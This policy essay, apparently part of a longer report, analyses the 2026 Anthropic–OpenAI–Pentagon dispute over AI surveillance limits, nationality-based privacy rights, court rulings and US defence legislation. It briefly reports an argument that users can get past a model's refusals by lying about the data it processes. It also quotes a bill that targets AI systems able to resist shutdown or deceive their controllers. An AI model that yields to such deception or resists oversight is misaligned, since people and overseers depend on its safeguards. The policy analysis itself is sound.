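The proposal is clearer than Anthropic's wording, but it leaves out what Anthropic cared about most. Amodei was concerned about what a model can do with scattered records after an agency has bought them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, he told his staff that, late in the negotiations, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Anthropic refused. Under Wittes's definition, an agency could buy the records without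 Claude's help and then have Claude analyse them.

The term "American nationals" also leaves out the engineer and the student. Wittes acknowledged that his version probably wouldn't stop ICE from using Claude to find migrants. He proposed that Anthropic not sell to ICE at all, and cited press reports that the company had no contracts with the agency.

### Whose approach protects more

Amodei attacked OpenAI's deal in a memo to his staff, written within hours of the deal's announcement on February 27 and leaked on March 4. He called safeguards like OpenAI's "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" when used for military work. He argued that a model can't determine whether a human is supervising it or whether the data it processes comes from Americans or foreigners, and that a user can get past its refusals by lying about the data. He also pointed out that Hegseth could change the Pentagon's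 policy on human control of weapons by himself.

OpenAI responded publicly that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later change would not loosen it. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reported that, according to a spokesperson, the military could use publicly available information only for authorized national security missions. This didn't resolve Anthropic's worry, because an authorized mission could still involve bulk data on Americans.

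OpenAI then partly conceded the point. Altman called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), and on March 2 the company added its clause on U.S. persons, which covers data bought from brokers. Lawyers and some employees still worried that words such as "deliberate" allowed incidental collection, in which the government gathers Americans' data while officially looking for something else. Two days after the amendment, OpenAI's head of national security policy said the terms of the safeguards were still being negotiated.

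Amodei apologized on March 5. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that the memo was out of date and did not reflect his considered views. He did not withdraw its technical argument, which also applies to Anthropic's limit. If a model can't identify whose data it is processing, it can't enforce a limit that depends on nationality. Anthropic told the court that its usage policy gave it no special ability to oversee what the government did, so its limit depended on the Pentagon keeping its word.

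OpenAI has the stronger case on technical control because it runs classifiers on a system it hosts. Anthropic sought stricter wording on bulk data, but the Pentagon never agreed to it, so after March 2 OpenAI's signed clause protected Americans' purchased data better than Anthropic's proposal did.

The quarrel continued in October, when Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, asked in an interview whether OpenAI's deal had been principled or opportunistic. She accepted that other companies could reasonably set different limits. Vesti.bg's *Президентът на Anthropic атакува OpenAI заради сделка с Пентагона* reports that OpenAI responded by restating its three red lines.

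Neither company has clearly extended its surveillance limit to people outside the United States. OpenAI's principles, published in July, still refer to "mass domestic surveillance". Anthropic's share prospectus, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, describes its usage policy as barring "mass surveillance, including mass domestic surveillance", which on its face would protect the person in Berlin too. But Anthropic can loosen that policy for government customers, and in the same prospectus its founders list "intelligence collection" among the work it already does for the United States and its allies.

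## The case for protecting everyone, whatever their nationality

European critics noticed within days that the companies' limits on surveillance did not protect Europeans. On March 5, 2026, in.gr's *Οι Ευρωπαίοι δεν είναι Αμερικανοί* (2026) ("Europeans are not Americans") relayed to Greek readers a Euractiv report that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had objected to surveillance of foreigners. The next day, the campaign group Privacy International published *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?*, which calls the preoccupation with Americans "ridiculous and irresponsible". Kristina Irion (2026), who studies EU data law at the University of Amsterdam, argued in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* that when legal protection stops at the US border, the rest of the world becomes a legitimate target for mass surveillance with AI.

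These critics want a German citizen in Berlin to have the same protection as an American in Chicago. They disagree about who should provide it, and Irion has little trust in the companies.

### Why nationality should not matter

The argument starts from the idea that privacy is a human right. Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, every person has this right, and it restrains any government that monitors them. The right to vote, by contrast, depends on membership of a country, so Germany doesn't owe a Brazilian a vote. On this view, a company that writes a limit protecting only U.S. persons is treating a human right as a benefit of citizenship or residence.

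The harm from surveillance doesn't depend on the target's nationality. Amodei worried that a model could combine scattered records into a picture of someone's whole life, and it can do that to a German as easily as to an American. This surveillance also takes very few people. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that in Mali one consultant to the security services used Claude to build software that compiles mobile-phone companies' records into dossiers on individuals. Anthropic disclosed the case in a threat report. Yet if a US agency compiled the same dossiers on the same Malians as lawful foreign intelligence, it would not cross Anthropic's red line on domestic surveillance.

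In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, argued that all surveillance is problematic but that domestic surveillance is worse, because governments have unique power over their own citizens and residents, and authoritarian governments have historically depended on watching their own people. He still worried that the contract did not mention foreigners. OpenAI would not, for the time being, work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which he wrote "somewhat mitigates" this worry.

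A common answer is that governments also do things to foreigners that they would never do to citizens, such as invading their country or killing them in drone strikes. Privacy International warns that advanced surveillance could lead to autonomous weapons targeting people.

Both dangers are real, but they threaten different people. An American in Chicago has more reason to fear a government that uses surveillance to stay in power, while an Iranian in Isfahan has more reason to fear an air strike. A German in Berlin is fairly safe from both. So the case for protecting foreigners is most urgent in countries the United States might fight, which are also the countries its intelligence agencies have most reason to watch.

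Foreigners can't vote out the government that watches them. Supporters of a domestic limit cite voting as the reason a government must not spy on its own people, but universalists think people without a vote need a fixed rule even more. Altman seems to have felt this difficulty. According to Fox Business, he said surveillance abroad was the hardest part of OpenAI's agreement to reconcile, because he wants AI to be "democratized" and could see surveillance making that worse. He then deferred to the democratic process, although a person in Berlin has no part in the American one.

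Privacy International also argues that because AI companies sell to consumers all over the world, one whose privacy policy denied protection to non-Americans would look absurd. The group asks why the same company may then expose those people to government surveillance. The comparison isn't exact, because a privacy policy covers what a customer types into ChatGPT, while a Pentagon analyst would use the model on data from elsewhere, and many of the people in that data will never have been OpenAI's customers. Extending the argument to them requires appealing to privacy as a human right.

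If every country protects only its own people from surveillance, allies can also watch each other's. Suppose Germany's foreign intelligence service and the Pentagon bought the same model, each under a contract that barred surveillance of the buyer's own people. Each could use the model on the other's people, and they could swap the results without breaking either contract. This example is invented, but the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) bans the practice, which it calls *Ringtausch*, or sharing in a circle.

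Even a government that cares only about its own citizens has some reason to limit what it does abroad. Patel (2026) argued in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that using language models for foreign intelligence erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties.

### What human-rights law supports

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that the United States has ratified, forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with anyone's privacy. But under Article 2, a country owes the treaty's rights to people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The US government takes this to mean that a person must meet both conditions, so in its view the treaty doesn't protect people outside US territory.

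The UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts who monitor the treaty, rejected that reading again in its *Concluding observations on the fifth periodic report of the United States* (2023). It regretted that the United States still held to that reading, and cited its own case law, that of the International Court of Justice, and the practice of other states. The committee can't force the US government to agree. On the American reading, the treaty protects the German student in Boston but not the German in Berlin, or even an American who lives there, who has to rely on US law instead.

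German law goes further. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, collected foreigners' communications in bulk under a statute whose drafters assumed that the constitution, the Basic Law, did not protect foreigners abroad. Reporters Without Borders and seven individuals, some of them journalists, challenged the statute. In 2020 the Constitutional Court ruled that the Basic Law's protection against telecommunications surveillance covers foreigners abroad. This was the first time the court held that the Basic Law binds the BND abroad, according to *Consequences of the German Constitutional Court's Ruling on Germany's Foreign Intelligence Service*.

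The judges found no territorial limit in the constitution's text and thought that rights rooted in human dignity could not end at the border. They also noted that messages now travel by whatever route is technically convenient, and that the BND can reach deep into everyday life in other countries. If rights stopped at the border, they would lag behind what the state can do.

The court still allowed bulk surveillance. It accepted that Germany needs information that other states hide, and that no less intrusive method would produce comparable intelligence. It required the legislature to define the purposes of surveillance, limit how long the BND may keep traffic data (records of who contacted whom and when), protect journalists' and lawyers' confidential contacts, and set up independent oversight with the power to make final decisions. Before the BND passes data to another country, it must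 check that the recipient won't use it for political persecution or torture.

The court did not require equal treatment. The BND must still filter out the communications of Germans and of people in Germany, so foreigners abroad have rights against German intelligence, but weaker ones. The court left open whether the law may give citizens of other EU countries less protection than Germans.

One part of the court's reasoning counts against a military customer. The judges tolerated such broad powers partly because the BND generally has no power to act on what it learns. Other authorities have to make any arrests, and the law can restrict what the BND tells them. The Pentagon both gathers intelligence and carries out strikes. According to *Europe’s AI Blind Spot*, an analysis from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, Claude suggested target coordinates during the US attack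 on Iran in 2026. German law doesn't bind the Pentagon, but anyone who uses the court's reasoning to defend the Pentagon's bulk surveillance of foreigners can't rely on the same separation between gathering intelligence and acting on it.

The European Court of Human Rights took longer to protect people abroad. It had mainly asked whether a state had effective control over an area outside its territory, a test that hardly fits someone whose emails a foreign agency reads from a distance. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom*, decided in September 2023, two people outside Britain complained about interception by British intelligence agencies. The court held that they could rely on their right to privacy because the agencies did the intercepting and searching inside Britain. Tzanou (2023) found the judgment laconic and "largely undertheorised", and thought the court had missed a chance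 to send a clear message about cross-border surveillance. The judgment leaves unclear what a state owes people whose data its agents collect abroad.

The right that foreigners gained in *Wieder* is also limited. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights faulted Britain's bulk interception for lacking independent authorization, but asked for safeguards at every stage rather than an end to the practice. In 2018, at an earlier stage of the case, the court had found no violation in Britain's receipt of similar data from other countries, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Who is reading your email…?* (2018) explains. The 2018 finding seems to offer less protection against circular sharing than the German ruling.

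The courts therefore support rights for foreigners, but not the outright ban on mass surveillance that Privacy International wants. The group quotes the UN human rights chief, who said that indiscriminate mass surveillance breaks international law because nobody can assess whether it is necessary and proportionate for each individual. The German and European judges accepted bulk collection without that individual assessment. A company that followed them could accept some bulk analysis of foreign data, but it would ask for a defined purpose, deletion of irrelevant data, protection for journalists and outside review, for the person in Berlin too.

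### Objections from security and business

Governments can't learn what foreign states are planning without data on foreigners. Irion would keep an exception for national security, but would limit it to national defence and exclude wars of aggression. Privacy International objects to indiscriminate surveillance, but its objection doesn't rule out watching a particular person for a particular reason. Such targeted surveillance is enough if an agency already suspects an arms dealer, but not for finding threats nobody has identified yet, which the German court considered a large part of the purpose of bulk collection.

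A government that restrains itself also has no guarantee that its rivals will do the same. Germany's judges replied that applying German rights abroad restricts only Germany and imposes nothing on other states. Campaigners hoped other countries would follow, and an article published by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, said the ruling "sends an international signal". But the judges also noted that the United States, Britain and France have similar surveillance powers, and that the BND needs intelligence of its own to contribute when it cooperates with them. So Germany did limit itself unilaterally, but the limits were loose enough for the BND to keep up with its partners.

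The commercial objection is harder to answer. Anthropic lost its Pentagon work over a surveillance limit that protected only Americans. Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* cites a New York Times report that the company had agreed to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and had objected only to its use on unclassified commercial bulk data on Americans. Had it refused the NSA work too, it would have had even less chance of a deal. One participant in an online discussion of *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* opposed mass surveillance of anyone, American or not, but complained that Anthropic's critics often failed to consider the complexity of its situation.

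Privacy International says companies that can't get guardrails into their government contracts should perhaps not work with governments at all. Refusing would keep a company from taking part in something it thinks is wrong, but it would do little for the person in Berlin if a competitor signed the same day, as OpenAI did. The Pentagon now has eight suppliers to choose from, so refusing would protect people abroad only if most of the leading developers joined in.

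Some companies publish usage limits that don't mention nationality. Microsoft says its terms forbid "the mass surveillance of civilians", according to Common Dreams' *Americans Agree*, and it has cut off part of its service to the Israeli military. But when The Guardian reported on ICE's growing use of Microsoft's cloud, the company replied that it did not believe ICE was conducting mass surveillance. A broadly worded limit restricts a supplier less when the supplier decides which activities it covers.

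### Contract terms, a deal with the EU, or a treaty

Privacy International wants companies to respect everyone's privacy in every government contract, and to publish the terms so outsiders can check them. It also wants governments to regulate data brokers, since any government can buy from them.

A limit that protects everyone equally has a practical advantage, because nobody has to work out whose data the model is processing. Amodei had argued that a model can't make this distinction, and older technology has trouble with it too. The German court found that the BND's filters could not fully separate out Germans' communications, so staff sometimes read those communications before deleting them. Even with equal protection, someone still has to decide when ordinary intelligence analysis becomes mass surveillance.

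Irion expects contractual safeguards to fail. She thinks only safeguards built into the model would be a reliable deterrent, and that companies won't build them because it would be bad for business. She also rejects the idea that governments should negotiate with AI companies on behalf of their own citizens, since that would repeat the American distinction between protected and unprotected people.

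She would rather the EU insist, in its talks with the United States, that Europeans' data get the same safeguards as Americans', and that the arrangement be reciprocal. The Heinrich Böll Foundation also wants "meaningful protections for Europeans" in any transatlantic agreement on AI or data.

The EU has some leverage because it controls the terms on which companies may send Europeans' personal data to the United States. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) recounts how the EU's top court struck down two transatlantic data arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, because US surveillance law fell short of European standards. The current arrangement, the 2023 Data Privacy Framework, followed President Biden's Executive Order 14086, which promised foreigners some safeguards.

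That protection looks fragile. An EU court upheld the framework in September 2025 but considered only the facts as of July 2023. Since then, the Trump administration has dismissed members of the US board that oversees surveillance, leaving it unable to function. Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who brought the case, has appealed. Europeans may also struggle to find out whether the safeguards work. In June 2025, a court in Bonn accepted that a service provider could refuse to tell someone whether US agencies had accessed their data, because US secrecy rules barred the provider from answering.

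Reciprocity would also require Europe to offer something. The EU's AI Act exempts military and national security uses, and the Centre for Future Generations reports that France, supported by Italy and Sweden, pushed to widen the national security exemption. An American negotiator could fairly ask which EU rule on AI protects Americans from French intelligence. After Edward Snowden's revelations about the NSA, the Carnegie Endowment's *Europe's Double Standards on Privacy* (2013) similarly complained that Europeans' anger was at odds with their own appetite for data. European governments also depend on the United States for defence, which the Heinrich Böll Foundation thinks partly explains their near silence on the Anthropic dispute. Even a successful deal would protect only Europeans, such as the German in Berlin, and leave out the Malian and the Iranian.

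Irion's larger proposal is for binding multilateral rules that would require governments to respect privacy and the confidentiality of digital communications when they use AI. Of the three remedies, only this one could address the worry about acting alone, because every party would accept the same limits at once. It could also close the loophole that lets allies watch each other's people.

The prospects for a treaty on surveillance are poor. At a summit on military AI in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, even though it was non-binding, compared with about 60 at the previous summit in 2024. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it. A surveillance treaty would be harder to agree on because it would restrict secret government programmes and need a way to check them. It would also have to state that it covers people outside a country's territory.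 Otherwise, the United States could join it and interpret it as excluding them, as it does with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

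## The case for setting the limits by legislation

Emil Michael objected that Anthropic's terms went beyond the laws Congress had passed. Several American lawyers and policy analysts share his worry about companies making rules for the military, but they conclude that Congress should pass more laws. They don't want a chief executive and a defence secretary to settle in private how far the military may watch people or let machines choose targets. Giving the decision to Congress would make it more democratic for Americans, but would do less for a German citizen in Berlin.

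### Objections to regulation by contract

Most of the specific rules on what the US military may do with a frontier model come from agreements with individual suppliers. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called this "regulation by contract" and thought it inadequate for governing surveillance or autonomous weapons. She argued that contracts lack the public deliberation and durability of statutes. Contracts also bind only the parties that sign them. OpenAI's clause on U.S. persons does not bind Google or xAI, and the people an agency watches are not parties to any of these contracts.

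The way OpenAI added that clause shows how haphazard the process can be. The company negotiated its agreement in a few days. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees then signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of the App Store, and Altman posted the new wording on X. Public pressure had an effect, but it came from staff and customers, and a company that sold only to governments would have felt much less of it.

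Tillipman also pointed out that the Trump administration is cutting back the general rules for federal contracts, which leaves more to what each supplier can negotiate. A supplier's remedies for a breach usually come too late to prevent it.

The day before the Pentagon's deadline, *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) described the dispute as fundamentally an ordinary disagreement over a purchase. Daniel Castro is a vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with some corporate funding. He thought the Pentagon could buy elsewhere and Anthropic could decline to sell, but that two people bargaining should not set the boundaries of military AI. If a customer can remove a safeguard by applying pressure, everyone will treat that safeguard as negotiable.

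Castro would have Congress set the legal boundaries and the Pentagon publish detailed doctrine on human control and auditing. Procurement policy would follow those public standards. He would still let suppliers build in their own safeguards, as aerospace contractors do when they set operating limits, which puts him closer to Anthropic than to Hegseth on that point. His reason is that a technical control can catch a mistake that a legal review misses.

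In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (2026), Harvard law student David Gantt agrees with both of Anthropic's red lines but argues that the company should not be the one to draw them. Nobody elected Anthropic's leaders, and the public can't remove them, yet through their contract terms they would have decided for almost 350 million Americans what the military may do. A new chief executive or board could quietly rewrite those terms. Gantt notes that Anthropic has already weakened its own policy on when a model is too dangerous to release.

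People who like Anthropic's limits might object to another company's. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, imagines a more conventional president in 2029 who finds that xAI won't let the government use its model to process asylum claims or enforce civil rights. That president should be able to drop xAI, and Rozenshtein thinks the same principle applies to Anthropic now. This is probably the best argument against supplier limits, because it doesn't depend on whether a particular limit is wise.

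Rozenshtein also doubted that Anthropic's refusal could restrain the government, which would get unconstrained AI from another supplier. OpenAI signed a week later, although it kept some restrictions. Rozenshtein concluded that only legislation can outlast a change of supplier or president. President Biden's list of forbidden uses supports his point about presidents, since it lasted less than two years before Trump rescinded it. A president would need both chambers of Congress to repeal a statute.

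### The Senate and House texts

The most likely vehicle for such a law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy and authorizes spending. Kraus (2026) found in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 had gone through this bill. Congress treats the bill as one it must pass, so a measure that would probably fail on its own has a better chance as part of it.

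The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill on June 10, 2026, five days after Trump signed his memorandum. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the text on AI largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. It also includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over the lethal use of force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

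The committee would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already uses this phrase without clearly defining it, so the Senate text spells out some of what it demands:

- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, and shut it down.
- The system must have fail-safes that allow manual control.
- It must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
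- The Pentagon must test it in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt.

A central repository would collect failures and near misses. The text also bans AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

These rules are much less strict than Anthropic's red line. Liang describes the committee as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons and urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that, under the existing directive, a person can exercise judgment by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. The Senate text would add the means to stop the weapon. The tests might not be any good, because the Pentagon has proposed cutting the budget of the office responsible for them by two-thirds.

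The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would require the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within a year, including procedures to identify who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. Trump had already ordered the directive updated within 90 days. The House committee also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models quickly, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

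The choice between the two versions matters most when a defence secretary wants looser rules. Under the Senate version, the secretary would have to ask Congress to change the law. The House version would let the secretary rewrite much of the policy, as long as it still covered the topics on Congress's list.

Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand, also Democrats, had each introduced a bill. Gillibrand's would also have banned the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons, but the committee left that ban out.

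### Whom the bills protect

The weapons rules protect people regardless of nationality. An operator must be able to stop a drone whether it is flying towards an American or an Iranian, and the Senate text also requires systems to comply with the law of armed conflict.

The Senate text is much weaker on surveillance. Liang found its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. The line on these rules in the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary mentions human judgment, testing, prohibited uses and incident reports, but not surveillance. Yet according to Amodei, bulk data on Americans was the last point of disagreement in Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon.

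The rival bills from Schiff, Slotkin, Gillibrand and Kelly go further, but Liang describes them, too, as protecting against *domestic* surveillance. That word leaves open whether a bill covers citizens, U.S. persons or everyone in the country, and it probably excludes foreigners abroad, such as a German in Berlin.

In June, Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina offered a more exact proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would bar the Pentagon from spending money on AI for certain domestic surveillance. It defines such surveillance as monitoring, tracking or profiling "conducted within the United States or directed against United States persons". Because either condition is enough, the definition covers the German engineer in Chicago, the German student in Boston, and the American living in Berlin. On a plain reading, OpenAI's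 clause might require both conditions.

The definition could even cover the German in Berlin if the analyst tracking that person works in Virginia, because the activity would then be conducted within the United States. But the amendment also states that nothing in it limits the defence secretary's authority over lawful foreign intelligence. That exception would probably remove any protection the definition had accidentally given the German.

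Foushee's ban also has a gap in its coverage of domestic surveillance. It applies only to surveillance that would require a warrant if a police officer did it, or that would break the Privacy Act or a Pentagon privacy directive. The Pentagon doesn't need a warrant to buy the records that worried Amodei, so it could still have a model analyse them if no other privacy rule forbids the purchase. To that extent the ban resembles the "any lawful use" standard, although Congress would have written it and tied it to funding.

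MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists the incident-reporting programme among the technology provisions in the bill the House passed in July, but doesn't mention Foushee's ban.

### The defence bill in December 2026

Congress had not finished the bill by early December, so none of these limits had become law. The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Senate never began debate, because a July 14 motion to proceed got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democratic senators had written most of the AI rules, but their party opposed the motion for reasons that had little to do with AI. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the bill's overall cost.

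Staff from the two armed services committees have been negotiating a compromise. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, used the delay to press for "robust guardrails" in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. But even the new command for autonomous warfare that the Pentagon wants has weak support, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Twelve senators were also asking congressional leaders to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*, which covered a speech Hegseth gave on December 5.

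If Congress doesn't enact a final bill before January 3, 2027, both versions expire and the committees start again. The new bills might set stricter limits, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. Democrats would still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, and by mid-November Democrats and allied independents had won at least 55 seats. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

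### Whether law can keep up

One objection to waiting for Congress is that it acts slowly, while developers release new models many times a year. Last year's defence act told the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models, but the framework isn't due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to finish assessing its major systems.

A statute can also be too rigid. Besides restricting surveillance, Foushee's amendment would ban spending on any advanced system that "could through reasonably foreseeable use or modification" act without human authorization to resist shutdown or deceive the people controlling it. Read literally, this might cover most of the capable models the Pentagon wants to buy. A company can correct a badly drafted usage policy much faster than Congress can amend a statute.

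Supporters of legislation can reply that Congress writes a defence bill every year and can use each one to correct the last. In the act for fiscal 2024, it required a briefing whenever the Pentagon changed its autonomous weapons directive. A year later it added annual reports on the weapons approved under the directive, and then notice of every waiver within 30 days. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a stricter law could expire after one or two years, so that Congress would have to revisit it. This reply is a reasonable answer to the worry about rigidity, but it's less convincing on speed, because all three requirements only make the Pentagon tell Congress what it is doing, and none forbids a use of AI.

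### Whether voters will protect foreigners

Even a law that is passed quickly and drafted well can leave the person in Berlin unprotected, because legislators answer to voters and foreigners abroad don't vote. Even the advocates of legislation write mostly about Americans. Gantt wants stronger protection for "the American people", and Castro treats surveillance of US citizens as the civil-liberties issue.

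Germany's example also suggests that foreigners shouldn't rely on elected majorities to protect them. A court rather than the legislature gave them rights against German intelligence, and Biden's safeguards for Europeans came from an executive order.

Congress has occasionally protected foreigners when an abuse was public and shocking enough. In 2005, after photographs of prisoners being abused at Abu Ghraib were published, it used defence legislation to ban cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in US custody, whatever their nationality and wherever they were held. Secret surveillance is less likely to prompt such a law, because it seldom produces photographs and someone in Berlin may never learn that an agency used a model to track them.

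Gantt's own history of surveillance law shows the same problem. He argues that durable protection comes from exposure, then public outrage, then legislation. His example is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 1978 after a Senate investigation revealed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and amended in 2008 after further revelations about the NSA. But the 2008 amendments also created Section 702, which lets the government target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The process Gantt describes therefore protected Americans, at least in part, but also gave the government a clearer legal basis for surveilling foreigners abroad.

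### Contract terms in the meantime

Gantt rejects using contract terms as a stopgap, even if legislation is slow and likely to favour people at home. He thinks an illusion of protection is more dangerous than an obvious lack of it, because people who believe a company is protecting them stop asking Congress to do so. He argues that if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, they would have taken effect quietly, and voters would have learned less about how the administration wanted to use AI.

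The events of 2026 only partly support Gantt's argument. Liang attributes the burst of Senate bills to unease over the administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy, including its treatment of Anthropic. A company's private limits therefore helped put the question before Congress. Gantt acknowledges that the standoff drew attention, and can answer that it did so only because the Pentagon refused the limits. That is a good reason to make companies publish their terms, as Privacy International wants, but a weaker reason for them to have none.

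Rozenshtein's objection is harder to answer, because a contract term lasts only while the government keeps buying from that supplier. The term could still protect someone during those months or years. Castro's version of the argument is compatible with such terms, because he would let suppliers keep their own safeguards alongside the law.

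## Whom existing US law protects from AI-assisted surveillance

US law protects some people well from surveillance, but the protection depends on a person's status and location, and on how the government got the information. These differences bear on Emil Michael's claim that a robust set of laws already governs surveillance. If he is right, a contract that allows any lawful use is safe, and Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance only repeats the law.

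### The Constitution at home and abroad

The Fourth Amendment protects "the people" from unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to conduct a search. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect a suspected trafficker, a Mexican citizen, when US drug agents and Mexican police searched his homes in Mexico without a US warrant. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that "the people" are those who belong to the national community or have a sufficient connection to the United States.

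On that reading, a German citizen in Berlin has no claim. In 2020 the court went further and stated that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution. The German engineer with a green card in Chicago is protected, and the German student in Boston almost certainly is too, because the student lives there lawfully and by choice. An American who moves to Berlin keeps a weaker form of the protection, since lower courts have generally held that a search of an American abroad must be reasonable but doesn't need a warrant.

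### Intercepted messages

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) adds rules for intelligence agencies. To wiretap someone inside the United States, the government generally has to show a special court, which sits in secret, probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. This rule applies to both the student and the engineer. In 2025, the government had about 606 targets under such individual court orders, and 557 of them were not U.S. persons, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies.

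The same report estimates that there were 349,823 targets under Section 702 of FISA, about 20 percent more than in 2024. Section 702 covers foreigners abroad whose messages pass through US phone, email and cloud companies. The court approves categories of intelligence and a set of procedures once a year, but no judge reviews individual targets. An analyst only has to conclude that the target is not a US person, is probably abroad, and is likely to have or communicate foreign intelligence.

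The target need not have done anything wrong. Foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign country that relates to US foreign affairs, so a German trade official could be a target. Agencies could also search the data to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States. But Section 702 does not permit bulk collection. An analyst has to justify each target separately, which gives even the person in Berlin some protection.

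Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but collection continues. In *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains that orders the court had already issued stay in force until they run out. The current ones last until March 17, 2027, as Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

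If Congress does nothing by March, the government will generally need a court order for each of these targets. The person in Berlin would then be better protected than under any of the warrant rules that reformers want to add to Section 702, since those rules concern searches for Americans' messages. That protection might not last, because in June Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

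The lapse may have weakened protections for Americans abroad. Congress had set all of FISA's Title VII to expire at once, including two sections that required the government to get a court order before targeting a U.S. person outside the country. For new surveillance carried out overseas, Americans abroad now seem to depend on the Fourth Amendment and an executive order that lets the attorney general, rather than a judge, decide whether there is probable cause.

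### Executive orders and the Posse Comitatus Act

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs intelligence work that FISA doesn't reach, mainly interception abroad. No court approves what agencies collect under it. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque 2026) lists one such programme, SOMALGET, through which the National Security Agency (NSA) recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas. Agencies have to follow procedures approved by the attorney general on what they may collect, keep and share about U.S. persons, but the order gives foreigners much less protection.

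President Biden tried to give foreigners more protection in 2022 with Executive Order 14086, which underpins the current EU-US data agreement. Under the order, agencies may intercept communications only for listed purposes, only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and never to suppress dissent. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence says these safeguards cover everyone, regardless of nationality or residence. However, only people in countries that the US government has approved, which include Germany but not Mali, can file a complaint. They are told when the review is finished, but not whether any surveillance took place.

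Oversight of the order is weak because it relies partly on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, most of whose members Trump dismissed. The board still published a review in September 2025, which found that the agencies had updated their policies as the order required. Europeans can learn from it what the policies are, but not whether analysts follow them. A president can also revoke the order at any time. The main deterrent to revoking it is probably commercial, since the EU approved the data agreement because of these safeguards, and thousands of companies rely on that agreement. The pending appeal against the agreement could remove that deterrent.

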